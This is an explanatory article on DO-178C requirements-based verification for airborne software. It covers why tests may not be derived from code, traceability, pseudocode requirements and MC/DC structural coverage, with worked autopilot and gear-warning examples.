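# Requirements-based verification and the rule against deriving tests from code

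## What does aviation certification ask of software tests?

Requirements-based verification checks software against a written statement of what it must do. Engineers derive each test and its expected output from these requirements, not from the code. In civil aviation, this is the usual route to approval for software in airborne equipment such as flight controls, engine controllers and cockpit displays. The governing document, in use since 2012, is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, an American standards body, wrote it jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which publishes the same text as ED-12C.

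In the United States, DO-178C's standing comes from an advisory circular rather than a law. The circular, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes DO-178C as an acceptable way to show compliance with the airworthiness rules, but not the only one. A company that chooses DO-178C must satisfy every objective that applies to its software. The European regulator, EASA, takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), which allows another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety. An FAA planning list (2025) mentions a potential revision of the circular, and EUROCAE's *Report on plans for deliverables and future work* (2025) lists documents in the DO-178C family for updating.

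### Software levels and objectives

How much a developer must show depends on what a failure could do to the aircraft. Engineers determine this in a system safety assessment, a process outside DO-178C, and give each piece of software a level from A to E. The table condenses DO-178C's failure definitions, as quoted in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012).

| Level | Failure condition | Effect of the failure | Objectives | With independence |
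|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, or extra work such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
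| E | No effect | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a statement that the developer must show to be true, for example that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. DO-178C also describes activities for achieving each objective, but a developer may substitute others if the certification authority agrees. Independence means that someone other than the person who made an item checks it, so engineers cannot verify requirements they wrote. Published counts of the objectives that require independence differ. The tool vendor Rapita Systems gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for levels A to D, which is three more than the table at every level. This suggests that the disagreement concerns objectives already in place at level D.

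In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument for safe software that DO-178C implies at each level. At level D, the developer must show that the software's requirements properly refine those of the system and that the finished program satisfies them. Level C adds a more detailed layer of requirements, along with the software architecture and source code. Level B adds objectives on compatibility with the target computer and on whether the requirements, architecture and code can be verified. It also requires independence for thirteen more objectives, including the check that source code complies with its requirements. Level A adds only two objectives but requires independence for twelve more. Holloway and Graydon classify everything level A adds as a matter of confidence, meaning that the claims about the software stay the same but the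 evidence for them must be stronger.

They found few stated reasons for any of this. The committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but its members agreed much less on why each one was there, and least on why an objective should start to apply at a particular software level.

### One requirement, from system document to test result

In *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski, Verocel's president, gives Wong working definitions of the two main layers of requirements. High-level requirements describe how the software should behave at its boundary with the rest of the system. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them.

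Developers also add behaviour that the requirements one level up do not specify. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) points out that any program of real size has structure that its top-level specification does not determine. DO-178C uses the term "derived requirements" for the requirements that record such additions. The developer must justify each one and pass it to the people responsible for the system, including those who assess its safety.

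In an invented example, the system document contains this requirement: the crew shall receive a warning when the aircraft is near the ground and the landing gear is not down. System engineers allocate it to software, and a software engineer writes the high-level requirement: the software shall turn the gear warning on when height is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked down, and shall turn it off otherwise. The designer then names the variables in a low-level requirement: set `gear_warning` to true if `height < 500` and `gear_locked` is false; otherwise set it to false.

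The altimeter sometimes marks a reading as invalid, and the high-level requirement does not cover that case. The designer adds a requirement that the software then use the last valid reading. This is a derived requirement, and the safety assessors need to see such additions because someone who knows the aircraft may notice that an old reading of 2,000 feet could keep the warning silent through a descent.

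Now a tester takes over. A test case consists of inputs, the conditions under which they apply and an expected result, which the tester works out from the requirement before anyone runs the code. Four cases for the gear warning could be:

- height 400, gear not locked: warning on
- height 400, gear locked: warning off
- height 500, gear not locked: warning off, because the requirement reads "below 500"
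- reading invalid, last valid height 400, gear not locked: warning on, from the derived requirement

A test procedure turns the cases into steps to carry out on the equipment, and the test result records what the software did. If the programmer had typed `<=` instead of `<`, the case at 500 feet would have produced a warning where the tester expected none.

DO-178C requires traceability, which means that engineers can follow the links between all these items in both directions. They can start from a system requirement and confirm that it was implemented and tested, or start from a piece of code and find the requirement that justifies it, or discover that none exists. According to Pothon, links from requirements to test cases help engineers check that the tests cover every requirement, links from test cases to procedures confirm that the procedures include every case, and links from procedures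 to results confirm that every procedure was run. DO-178C leaves the format of the links to the developer.

A requirement can be linked to a higher-level requirement and still be derived. For example, the rule about invalid readings could link to the gear-warning requirement and still count as derived, because it specifies behaviour beyond what that requirement covers. Pothon says that applying the concept correctly takes an experienced team.

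### The two-step analysis

Once the tests exist, the developer has to show that there are enough of them. DO-178C divides this into two analyses, and their order matters.

The first step is requirements coverage analysis, which can be done without looking at the code. An engineer checks that each requirement has both normal tests, which use valid inputs, and robustness tests, which use abnormal inputs and conditions, such as the invalid altimeter reading.

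A set of tests can pass this check and still miss part of the program. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a low-level requirement to assign to x twice the value of y. A programmer may write `x := 2 * y`, `x := y + y` or `x := y / 0.5`, and a tester who works from the requirement does not know which version is in the program. More seriously, the program may contain code that no requirement calls for. Suppose the gear-warning code has a branch that silences the warning whenever a maintenance switch is on, and no requirement mentions the switch. No test will set the switch, so the branch will stay in the aircraft untested, even though every requirement has its tests and they all pass.

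Structural coverage analysis is meant to catch this. The developer runs the requirements-based tests, records which parts of the code they exercised, and accounts for the rest. The maintenance branch would appear as code that no test had reached, and someone would have to explain whether a test was missing, a requirement was missing, or the code did not belong there. An official clarification that Hayhurst and colleagues reprint counts code as exercised only if a test has run it and someone has compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to.

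The objectives for both analyses stand in Table A-7 of the document, and the software level determines which of them apply.

| Objective in Table A-7 | What the developer must show | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Tests cover the high-level requirements | A, B, C, D |
| 4 | Tests cover the low-level requirements | A, B, C |
| 5 | MC/DC: each condition in a decision affects the outcome on its own | A |
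| 6 | Decision coverage: each decision comes out both true and false | A, B |
| 7 | Statement coverage: every statement runs | A, B, C |
| 8 | Tests exercise the data and control links between components | A, B, C |
| 9 | Correctness of machine code that does not trace to the source code | A |

Only objectives 5 and 9 separate level A from level B. Level D requires tests for the high-level requirements but no structural coverage. The maintenance branch could therefore remain in level D software that met all the certification requirements, though by definition a failure of that software would have only a minor effect on safety.

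### From DO-178A to DO-178C

The present rule took three decades to become explicit. The original DO-178 appeared in 1982 and DO-178A in 1985. DO-178A required structural testing, which means running the software on cases written from the source code. According to a later RTCA discussion paper that Hayhurst and colleagues quote, DO-178A did not define which types of structural testing were acceptable or how much each level of software needed.

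The committee rewrote the guidance from scratch for DO-178B, published in December 1992. Structural testing was no longer in the text, and developers now had to measure how much of the code their requirements-based tests exercised. An official answer to a frequently asked question confirmed that tests written from the code would not meet that objective, mainly because such tests use the program's own behaviour as the standard of correctness.

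Misreadings continued. Pothon singles out a note in DO-178B that appeared to tie the number of test cases to the software level and the coverage criterion. A tester who read it that way would keep adding cases until coverage was high enough, and the obvious place to find those cases is the code. Some developers also thought robustness tests were an addition that fell outside the requirements. The DO-178C committee, which met from 2005 to 2011, reworked the note and moved it from the main document to the supporting material. It also stated that robustness tests must come from requirements too, and added a paragraph under which only requirements-based tests count towards structural coverage. Pothon describes these changes as clarifications, in keeping with the committee's wish to revise the document "without raising the bar".

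Older editions are still in use. The FAA allows a company with sound DO-178B processes to keep using them for new software. One condition is that those processes have already produced certified software at the same level or higher. Software approved under DO-178A can also stay in use. DO-178A level 2, for example, satisfies levels B, C and D but not A. Some aircraft may therefore carry software approved under DO-178A, which required structural testing.

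### The vocabulary of proof

A test tries a program on chosen inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input at once. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, governs the use of proof in certified software. The basic terms fit on a program of three lines, which computes twice y by repeated addition:

```
x := 0; i := 0
while i < y do
    x := x + 2; i := i + 1
```

These lines are the implementation. The formal specification is a statement in a logical language of what they must achieve, and it usually has two parts. The precondition states what may be assumed at the start, here that y is a whole number and not negative. The postcondition states what must hold at the end, here x = 2 × y. (On a real computer, where whole numbers have a maximum size, the precondition would also need an upper limit on y.)

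Because the loop may run any number of times, the proof needs a loop invariant, a fact that stays true throughout. For this program, the invariant is that x = 2 × i and i ≤ y. It holds at the start, when x and i are both 0. Each pass preserves it, because x grows by 2 while i grows by 1, and the loop runs only while i is below y. Each pass also brings i closer to y, so the loop must stop. When it does, i is no longer below y, and the invariant rules out i being above y, so i = y and x = 2 × y.

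Invariants and other helping steps are called proof annotations. A proof checker is a program that examines each step and rejects the proof if one does not follow. It also checks the annotations, so a wrong invariant can make a proof fail but cannot get a faulty program accepted.

The specification has no such protection, because a proof shows only that a program agrees with its specification, not that the specification is right. Suppose the requirement called for three times y, but an engineer misread it and wrote x = 2 × y as the postcondition. The checker would still accept the program above.

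Tests derived from requirements likewise can't detect errors in those requirements. If the gear warning should sound at 1,000 feet but the system document specifies 500, all four test cases will still pass. The system requirements come from outside DO-178C, and Holloway and Graydon warn that if they are bad, a developer who follows the guidance may just implement them correctly. They also found no objective that directly requires proof that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete.

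## Why may tests not be written from the code?

A test written from the code inherits the code's mistakes, which are the ones testing is meant to find, while a test derived from a requirement inherits any mistake in the requirement instead. RTCA and EUROCAE explained their reasoning in an official answer to the question "Why is structural testing not a DO-178B/ED-12B requirement?", which is FAQ 44 in DO-248, their collection of clarifications. Hayhurst and colleagues reprint the answer.

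### What FAQ #44 rules out

Under FAQ #44, structural testing, which uses "test scenarios written from the source code, not from the requirements", does not meet the structural coverage objectives. A test added to close a coverage gap must also come from a high-level, low-level or derived requirement.

A company may still write and run tests derived from its code, but they earn no credit towards the coverage objectives. The binding text for this rule is the paragraph on structural coverage that the committee added to DO-178C. FAQ #44 is not binding because it belongs to DO-248, all of which Pothon classes as supporting information.

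Romanski is blunter in his interview with Wong, where he says that using "magic" tools that analyse code and generate tests from its structure violates DO-178C and all other software standards. He thinks the engineers who review projects for the FAA should fail any approach that is not requirements-based. His claim about all other standards is too broad, since DO-178A required structural testing.

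### An autopilot that ignores pitch

Suppose a requirement reads: the software shall disconnect the autopilot if airspeed is below 120 knots or pitch is above 25 degrees, and shall keep it connected otherwise. (Pitch is the angle of the aircraft's nose above the horizon.) The programmer forgets the second condition:

```
if airspeed < 120 then
    disconnect := true
else
    disconnect := false
```

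A tester who works from this code sees one decision with two outcomes and writes a test for each. Pitch does not appear in the code, so the tester leaves it at zero. A colleague who has only the requirement writes a third test, with a nonzero pitch.

| Written from | Airspeed | Pitch | Expected result | Actual result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 0 | Disconnect | Disconnect | Pass |
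| Code | 200 | 0 | Stay connected | Stay connected | Pass |
| Requirement | 200 | 30 | Disconnect | Stay connected | Fail |

The two tests written from the code run every statement and take the decision both ways. They also satisfy MC/DC, the coverage measure for level A, because the decision has only one condition. Both tests pass with complete coverage, but the autopilot stays engaged while the nose points 30 degrees up.

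This is the first argument in FAQ #44: a tester who starts from the code cannot find a requirement that the programmer never implemented. A stricter coverage measure would not help. Hayhurst and colleagues show that two tests like these cannot distinguish the decision "A or B" from "A". If the code contained both conditions, MC/DC would require a further test in which only pitch is out of range. The faulty code has no pitch condition, so MC/DC does not require that test.

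Reading the code can also lead a tester to the wrong expected result. FAQ #44 describes a natural tendency to treat the code's actual output as correct. Suppose the programmer remembered pitch but typed 102 instead of 120. At 110 knots in level flight, the program keeps the autopilot connected, and a tester who reads the code, or runs it and copies the output, will write "stay connected" as the expected result. The test then passes as long as the fault remains. A tester who reads the requirement will write "disconnect", and the test will fail on its first run.

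The mistyped limit also illustrates another claim in FAQ #44, given there without an example, that structural testing may miss simple coding errors. A test written from the code can still expose a crash without reference to the requirements, because a crash is wrong under almost any requirement. Such tests tend to miss errors that produce a plausible wrong answer.

Hayhurst and colleagues add that structural testing cannot rule out unintended function. A tester who works from the gear-warning code described earlier will find the maintenance branch, which no requirement calls for, and write a test that sets the switch and expects silence. The coverage report will then show the branch as tested, so its readers will have no reason to ask why the branch exists.

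EASA made the same point in a draft memorandum on DO-178B that it sent to industry for comment shortly before DO-178C appeared. Tests written to drive every decision in a module should always reach 100% coverage, so the figure can't be used to detect unintended behaviour. They can even cover code that never runs in the finished program because the rest of the software never produces the values needed to reach it.

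According to Hayhurst and colleagues, structural testing can at best confirm that the compiled code and the processor carry out the source code properly. This checks the compiler and the hardware without showing whether the source code is correct.

### Inputs, expected results and authors

"Do not write tests from the code" can be a rule about where the inputs come from, where the expected result comes from, or who writes the test. The two autopilot faults help distinguish the rule about inputs from the rule about expected results.

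| Inputs from | Expected result from | Pitch condition missing | 102 typed for 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | Missed | Missed |
| Requirement | Code | Missed | Missed |
| Code | Requirement | Missed while pitch stays at zero | Found, if the tester tries 102 knots |
| Requirement | Requirement | Found | Found |

If the expected result comes from the code, the tests will miss both faults, however well the tester chose the inputs. Even the test at 200 knots and 30 degrees would pass, because the tester would have recorded "stay connected" as the expected result. Taking only the inputs from the code does less harm. A tester who sees the number 102 in the program may well try values around it, and can then see from the requirement that the autopilot should have disconnected at every one of them. But such inputs miss behaviour that the code leaves out.

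The arguments in FAQ #44 therefore most strongly support a rule against deriving expected results from the code. They support the same rule for inputs mainly because inputs chosen from the code can omit cases. That is still a serious reason, since no other part of the test can make up for a case that nobody tried.

FAQ #44 does not cover who should write the test. DO-178C covers that separately, under independence, and Pothon notes that the 2012 revision brought the topic into section 6.2, the overview of verification. Under that section, the person who creates the low-level test cases should not be the person who wrote the source code from the same low-level requirements, but this applies only where an objective requires independence. Level C requires low-level tests but not independence for them, so one engineer may write both the code and its tests, provided the tests come from the requirements.

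The reason to have different people write the code and the tests is that one person may misread a requirement the same way both times. Suppose an engineer reads "or" in the autopilot requirement as "and", so that the autopilot should disconnect only when the aircraft is both slow and steep. The engineer writes the code accordingly, then writes a test from the requirement and wrongly concludes that at 200 knots and 30 degrees the autopilot should stay connected. The test passes, although both its inputs and its expected result came from the requirement. A second reader would probably have caught the mistake, unless the wording misled both of them.

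A tool can also generate the tests without reading the code. In *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics*, Sun, Brain and colleagues generate tests from low-level requirements that an engineer has rewritten as preconditions and postconditions. Their tool ignores the body of the function under test and lists the combinations of conditions that the tests should cover. For each combination, it asserts that no input can produce it and passes the assertion to a model checker, a program that searches for counterexamples. Any counterexample supplies the inputs for a test.

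Sun and colleagues apply MC/DC to the requirement instead of the code and add the boundary values. This gives eight combinations for the autopilot requirement. Either of the two with pitch above 25 degrees and airspeed at or above 120 knots would expose the missing condition.

Their motive was cost. They estimate that an engineer needs two days to write, debug and review the low-level tests for one procedure, and that a program of 250,000 lines has about 10,000 procedures. They convert this to 50 person-years, though 20,000 working days is closer to 90. They also report a common view that low-level testing has relatively little value. The amount of work helps explain why companies buy tools that generate tests from code.

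### Tests that record what the program does now

A common defence of code-derived tests is that they protect a working program from later damage. Engineers run the program, store its outputs and repeat the runs after each change. If a programmer accidentally changes a speed threshold from 120 to 130 knots, the output at 125 knots will no longer match the stored result. This comparison detects the change whether or not the old output was right.

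The defence is correct but incomplete, because stored outputs preserve faults as well as correct behaviour. If the stored results include the case at 200 knots and 30 degrees, the test passes while the pitch condition is missing and fails once someone adds it. An engineer must then decide whether the old or the new output is correct, which requires checking the requirement, not the stored result.

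Requirements-based tests can also be repeated after a change, and NASA's software engineering handbook lists regression testing among their benefits. The test at exactly 120 knots in level flight, where the autopilot is required to stay connected, would also catch the change to 130. Stored outputs provide additional checks only where the requirements-based tests leave gaps.

When EASA consulted industry on its draft memorandum, the engineering company Emcosys wrote that regression tests are usually based on an analysis of what a change affects, and that they show the change works but not that the system as a whole behaves as it did before. Emcosys asked for guidance, and EASA replied that regression strategy was very important but that DO-178B already covered it. A company with the same worry can still store outputs and test against them for its own use, since the rule only denies those tests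 credit.

### Low-level requirements that restate the code

A developer can also follow the rule while defeating its purpose. DO-178C accepts tests derived from low-level requirements, but if those requirements are nearly as detailed as the code, this is almost the same as deriving tests from the code itself.

Pseudocode is the clearest case. It describes a program's logic in a mix of ordinary words and programming keywords. In the autopilot example, a designer who forgot about pitch might write this low-level requirement: IF airspeed is below 120 THEN disconnect ELSE stay connected. The programmer copies it into a programming language. A tester then derives two tests from the requirement, at 100 and 200 knots. These are the same tests that were derived from the code earlier, but now they count as requirements-based tests.

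According to EASA's draft, some companies used pseudocode as their low-level requirements, and a few claimed that the pseudocode for a whole module was a single requirement. EASA objected that in those cases nobody had written any low-level requirements, because the pseudocode was already an implementation of requirements that remained unstated. Each level normally contains more requirements than the one above it. EASA remarked that a pseudocode design reverses this pattern and resembles reverse engineering. It classed tests based on such requirements as a kind of structural testing.

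The companies replied that they would find any error because they reviewed the pseudocode against the high-level requirements and kept the links between the two. EASA did not accept this. Without real low-level requirements, the project cannot review those requirements against the level above or review the code against them. Reviewers also make mistakes even when they carry out every review. DO-178B included structural coverage analysis to catch what reviews miss, so reviews cannot replace it.

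A link between two requirements does not show that one fully implements the other. The high-level autopilot requirement mentions both airspeed and pitch, and the pseudocode covers only airspeed, but an engineer can still link them. A table of links would then show the high-level requirement as implemented, and only someone who read both texts would see that half of it is missing. Romanski told Wong that Verocel attaches a written explanation to each link that is not obvious, and that reviewers examine these explanations like any other document. This at least gives someone a reason to read the two requirements side by side.

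The rule itself is more settled than the question of how closely a low-level requirement may resemble the code. Under EASA's draft, low-level requirements should not specify the structure of the source code. Romanski, who rejects code-derived tests outright, says that low-level requirements are often arranged to reflect that structure. The draft allows some pseudocode alongside real requirements, such as an if-then-else layout that makes a requirement easier to follow. The developer must then show that the pseudocode adds no unintended behaviour and that the tests cover the requirements rather than the layout. EASA considers words such as "case", "default" and "until" too close to a programming language.

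Reverse-engineered requirements are harder to spot because they can be written in good English. An engineer reads the finished code, describes what it does, labels the description a low-level requirement and derives tests from it. The tests trace to the requirement and the requirement traces to the code, but the finished documents may not show whether the requirement or the code was written first.

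The duty to justify each derived requirement is a partial answer, since "the code does this" would be a poor reason for silencing a gear warning. But the duty helps only with behaviour that someone has added. If the code omits the pitch condition, a description of the code omits it too, leaving no derived requirement to question.

The avionics trial by Sun and colleagues shows how easily it can become unclear whether a test comes from the requirements or from the code. The team added formal requirements to existing Rolls-Royce code for a health monitor and a temperature sensor component. The generated tests reached every statement in ten of the eleven subprograms listed, and 68.75% of the statements in the other. Where coverage fell short, the team had to refine the formal requirements and investigate how the tool represented them. A coverage gap may well mean that a requirement is incomplete,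 but if the engineer completes it by describing the unreached lines, the new test is still derived from the code.

### CAST-15 and the merging of levels

When low-level requirements restate the code, the tests of the high-level requirements remain a safeguard. A test of the original autopilot requirement at 200 knots and 30 degrees would still fail, regardless of the pseudocode. This safeguard weakens if the developer merges the two levels of requirements.

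CAST-15, a 2003 position paper by a group of specialists from several aviation authorities called the Certification Authorities Software Team, recommended against merging high-level and low-level requirements, though it was not official policy. DO-178B allowed a single level of requirements where the system requirements were already detailed enough for programmers to write code from them, but that level had to meet the objectives for both high-level and low-level requirements. Some companies used this allowance for complex software. They put both kinds of requirement into one document without marking which was which, left out the links between them and failed to identify derived requirements.

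EASA's draft treats the two levels of requirements as the "what" and the "how" of the software. When they are mixed, reviewers struggle to check one against the other. Derived requirements can go unnoticed and so never reach the safety assessors. The software also becomes harder to change, because engineers cannot easily trace what a change will affect. EASA did not forbid a single level for simple cases, but it wanted the developer to justify it and explain how the software would meet each objective.

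The advice has since moved into DO-248C, the edition of the clarifications that accompanies DO-178C. EASA proposed dropping merged requirement levels and pseudocode from the next issue of its memorandum because FAQ #81 now covered the first and FAQ #82 the second. FAQ #81 advises against merging levels even where a single step from requirements to code is possible. DO-178C itself adds only a note that a developer may have to justify using a single level of requirements.

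Design models raise the same difficulty. These are diagrams of the software's logic, often precise enough for a tool to generate the source code from them. QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, complained that one section of EASA's draft discouraged merged requirements, while the section on models let developers relabel and combine the same processes. EASA rejected the objection, arguing that the extra checks it required on models gave similar assurance.

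Under the draft, developers should show that tests based on the requirements above such a design model cover the whole model. They may write tests from the model itself only for derived requirements that those tests cannot fully cover.

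## How does structural coverage check requirements-based tests?

Testers may not derive their tests from the code, but once the tests have run, structural coverage analysis uses the code to judge whether they were good enough. According to RTCA and EUROCAE's FAQ #43, reprinted by Hayhurst and colleagues, the analysis provides evidence that the tests exercised the code to the degree its software level requires, and it shows how thorough they were. It also supports the claim that the software has no unintended function, which the tests alone cannot do. If the tests show that every intended function works, and the analysis shows that they adequately tested all the code, the software is much less likely to contain code that does something else. RTCA and EUROCAE claim only "a greater level of confidence" on this point, not proof.

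Tests that are thorough for one program may not be thorough for another that meets the same requirement. *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)* (Chilenski, 2001), a study for the FAA, uses the example of a program that takes three lengths and names the type of triangle they form, or reports that they form none. One programmer checks first whether the lengths can form a triangle, then finds the type. Another finds the type first, then checks validity separately for each of the three types. A tester who tries the lengths 1, 2 and 9 exercises the only validity check in the first program but just one of three in the second, and would find no reason in the requirements to try more.

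### Statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC

DO-178C uses three increasingly strict measures of structural coverage, which are defined using the terms "condition" and "decision". A condition is a true-or-false expression without logical operators, such as `airspeed < 120`. A decision is a whole true-or-false expression, made of one condition or several joined by operators such as "and" and "or".

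The table shows the measures applied to a program that runs a statement if "A or B" is true. TF stands for a test in which A is true and B is false. The last row shows a stricter measure that DO-178C does not require.

| Measure | What the tests must do | Enough for "A or B" | A faulty decision that would still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | TF | Always true |
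| Decision coverage | Make each decision true and false | TF, FF | A alone |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition affects the outcome on its own | TF, FT, FF | A or B, but not both |
| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination | TT, TF, FT, FF | None |

Suppose a statement should run when A or B is true. Statement coverage is weak because a single test with A true runs the statement, and a program that ignored both conditions and always ran it would pass that test too. Decision coverage adds a test in which the decision is false, but B can be false in every test, so the tests would still pass if B were missing from the code.

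Making every condition take both values would not solve the problem. The tests TT and FF do that, and they also make the decision both true and false, but "A and B", "A or B", "A" alone and "B" alone would all give the same results. The two conditions always change together, so the tests cannot show which one caused the outcome to change.

For the decision "A or B", MC/DC requires tests that show the effect of each condition separately. Tests FF (both false) and TF (only A true) differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A must have caused the change. FF and FT do the same for B. Engineers call two such tests an independence pair. The three tests leave out TT, so they can't distinguish "or" from "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of the two conditions is true.

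Decision coverage and MC/DC also require the tests to exercise every entry and exit point in the program. Hayhurst and colleagues dislike the phrase "MC/DC testing" because coverage is a measure of tests, not a way of writing them.

### Why MC/DC needs about n + 1 tests

Testing every combination of n independent conditions takes 2ⁿ tests, because each added condition doubles the number. The number of tests needed for MC/DC grows much more slowly, because independence pairs can share tests. For a decision that joins its conditions with "or", the tester starts with one test in which every condition is false, then adds one test per condition, making only that condition true. Each added test forms a pair with the first, for a total of n + 1 tests. For "and", the tester starts with every condition true and makes one false at a time.

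In an exercise by Hayhurst and colleagues with 36 conditions, MC/DC needs 37 tests, while testing every combination of condition values needs about 69 billion. At 100 tests a second, the full set would take almost 22 years.

Decisions of this size are rare. Chilenski counted the conditions in the true-or-false expressions of five level A systems from 1995. Of roughly 20,000 expressions, 16,491 had a single condition, for which MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage. Another 296 had six or more conditions, and two of those had at least 36. MC/DC therefore makes a difference for about a fifth of the expressions, and testing every combination of conditions would have been impossible for a handful.

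### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

Under DO-178B's strict definition of independence, only the condition in question may change between the two tests of a pair. Engineers call this unique-cause MC/DC. Its advantage is that nobody needs to analyse the decision's logic, since the one condition that changed must have caused the new outcome.

The strict definition cannot be met when a condition appears twice. In "(A and B) or (A and C)", DO-178B counts each A as a separate condition. To show the effect of the first A, a tester would have to change it while holding the second A fixed, which is impossible because they are the same variable. The problem also arises when two different conditions depend on the same input, such as `x = 0` and `x ≠ 0`.

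Masking MC/DC avoids this by allowing other conditions to change as long as they cannot affect the outcome. A false input to an "and" masks the other inputs, since the result is false whatever they are. A true input to an "or" also masks the others, since the result is always true. In the example, the tester sets B to true and C to false. Because C is false, "A and C" is always false, so if changing A changes the outcome, the effect must have come through the first A.

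Masking also gives testers more test pairs to choose from. To show the effect of A in "A or (B and C)", testers must keep "B and C" false in both tests, which three combinations of B and C do. Unique-cause MC/DC requires the same combination in both tests, so there are three possible pairs. Masking allows the combination to differ between the tests, which gives nine.

Masking can also reduce the number of tests. The decision "(A or B) and (C or D)" needs five tests under the unique-cause rule, but these four satisfy masking MC/DC:

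| A | B | C | D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | F | T | F | True |
| F | T | F | T | True |
| F | F | T | F | False |
| T | F | F | F | False |

The second and third tests form the pair for B. C and D both change between them, but "C or D" stays true, so the change in outcome must come from B.

Chilenski compared the unique-cause and masking forms of MC/DC, along with a hybrid that allows masking only for linked conditions. He found little difference in the errors they would detect, but argued that masking costs less because more sets of tests satisfy it, and he recommended it. Tests written from the requirements are therefore more likely to satisfy masking MC/DC without additions, so the tester has less reason to break the rule against deriving tests from code. According to Hayhurst and colleagues, members of the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST) agreed at a February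 2001 meeting that masking should be acceptable.

### An unrequested flag in the autopilot code

The autopilot requirement from earlier calls for disconnection below 120 knots or above 25 degrees of pitch. Suppose that the programmer now remembers both conditions but adds a third, which no requirement mentions:

```
if (airspeed < 120 or pitch > 25) and not maintenance then
    disconnect := true
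else
    disconnect := false
```

A tester derives three tests from the requirement. The maintenance flag is off in all of them, because nothing in the requirement suggests turning it on.

| Test | Airspeed | Pitch | Maintenance flag | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | Off | Disconnect | Disconnect |
| 2 | 200 | 30 | Off | Disconnect | Disconnect |
| 3 | 200 | 0 | Off | Stay connected | Stay connected |

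All three tests pass. They run every statement and make the decision both true and false, so statement coverage and decision coverage are complete. At level B, DO-178C requires nothing stricter for decisions, so the coverage report would give no reason to look further.

Tests 1 and 3 form the MC/DC pair for airspeed, and tests 2 and 3 form the pair for pitch. MC/DC analysis reveals the maintenance flag, which has no pair because it never changed. An engineer on a level A project would have to explain why the code contains a condition that the tests did not exercise.

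The weaker measures miss the flag only because the programmer put it inside an existing decision. In the gear-warning code described earlier, the maintenance switch had its own branch, so statement coverage was enough to reveal it.

### Four passing tests and a coverage gap

A coverage gap can also reveal a simple coding mistake. In Example 11 of Hayhurst and colleagues' tutorial, the requirement is "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" is the exclusive or. The programmer types B instead of A, so the code reads "B and (B xor C)". Reviewers have accepted the project's four requirements-based tests as adequate.

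| Test | A | B | C | Required result | Result from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | F | T | False | False |
| 2 | T | F | F | False | False |
| 3 | T | T | F | True | True |
| 4 | T | T | T | False | False |

Every test passes, although the code never reads A. Coverage is still incomplete, because the tests do not show that the B inside the brackets affects the outcome. In tests 1 and 2, the first B is false, which makes the whole decision false and masks the bracket. In tests 3 and 4, B is true, so no test shows how the bracket affects the outcome when B is false. If the code had been correct, the same four tests would have satisfied masking MC/DC, because A is true in test 2 and the bracket would have determined the outcome.

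The gap alone does not identify the mistake. An engineer has to go back to the requirement to write the missing test, which needs B to be false and the bracket to be visible. According to the requirement, the bracket is visible when A is true. If C is also true, the result should be true, but the program returns false.

An engineer who looked only at the code would find no test that closes the gap, because the B inside the brackets can't be false while the B outside them is true. They might well attribute the gap to a repeated variable, record it as unavoidable and leave the mistake in place.

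Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, consider a simpler version of this mistake, in which the requirement is "A and B" but the code reads "A and C". MC/DC of the requirement needs three tests, and the value of C in each is left to chance, so there are eight possible sets of tests. In six of them, at least one test fails. In one, every test passes but coverage analysis shows a gap. In the last, C has the same value as B in every test, so every test passes with full coverage. These counts are not a detection rate, because real testers do not choose C at random. They do show that coverage analysis can expose some problems that the test results miss, but not all of them.

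### How a developer may explain a gap

DO-178C allows a limited set of explanations for code that the tests did not exercise. DO-178B listed missing tests, inadequate requirements, dead code and deactivated code. DO-178C widened the dead code category to extraneous code, meaning any code that does not trace to a requirement. Dead code is extraneous code that can never run in the finished product. The maintenance flag would not count as dead, because someone could turn it on.

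| Explanation | What the developer must do | How it could apply to the maintenance flag |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | Add a test from the existing requirement and check why the earlier analysis missed it | A requirement for maintenance mode exists, but nobody tested it |
| Inadequate requirement | Correct or add the requirement, then derive tests from it and run them | Mechanics need the flag on the ground, but nobody wrote this down |
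| Extraneous code, including dead code | Remove it, assess the effect and repeat tests where necessary | A programmer left it in after trials in the laboratory |
| Deactivated code | Show that it cannot run by accident, or test it in the configuration that uses it | A documented ground-test configuration uses it, but this aircraft does not |

Example 11 adds another possibility, a coding error, which the developer corrects before running the tests again. Sometimes a test cannot reach a piece of code, for instance where the program polls the hardware. Hayhurst and colleagues then expect a documented analysis that identifies the code and explains why no test exercised it.

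In Chilenski's experience, the most common cause of a coverage gap is a design or coding decision that nobody documented. Most such decisions should have become derived requirements, and the testers would then have written tests for them. He therefore values coverage analysis mainly for exposing flaws in a company's process, rather than for finding individual errors. If a designer's undocumented decision caused a gap, that designer's other decisions may need checking too.

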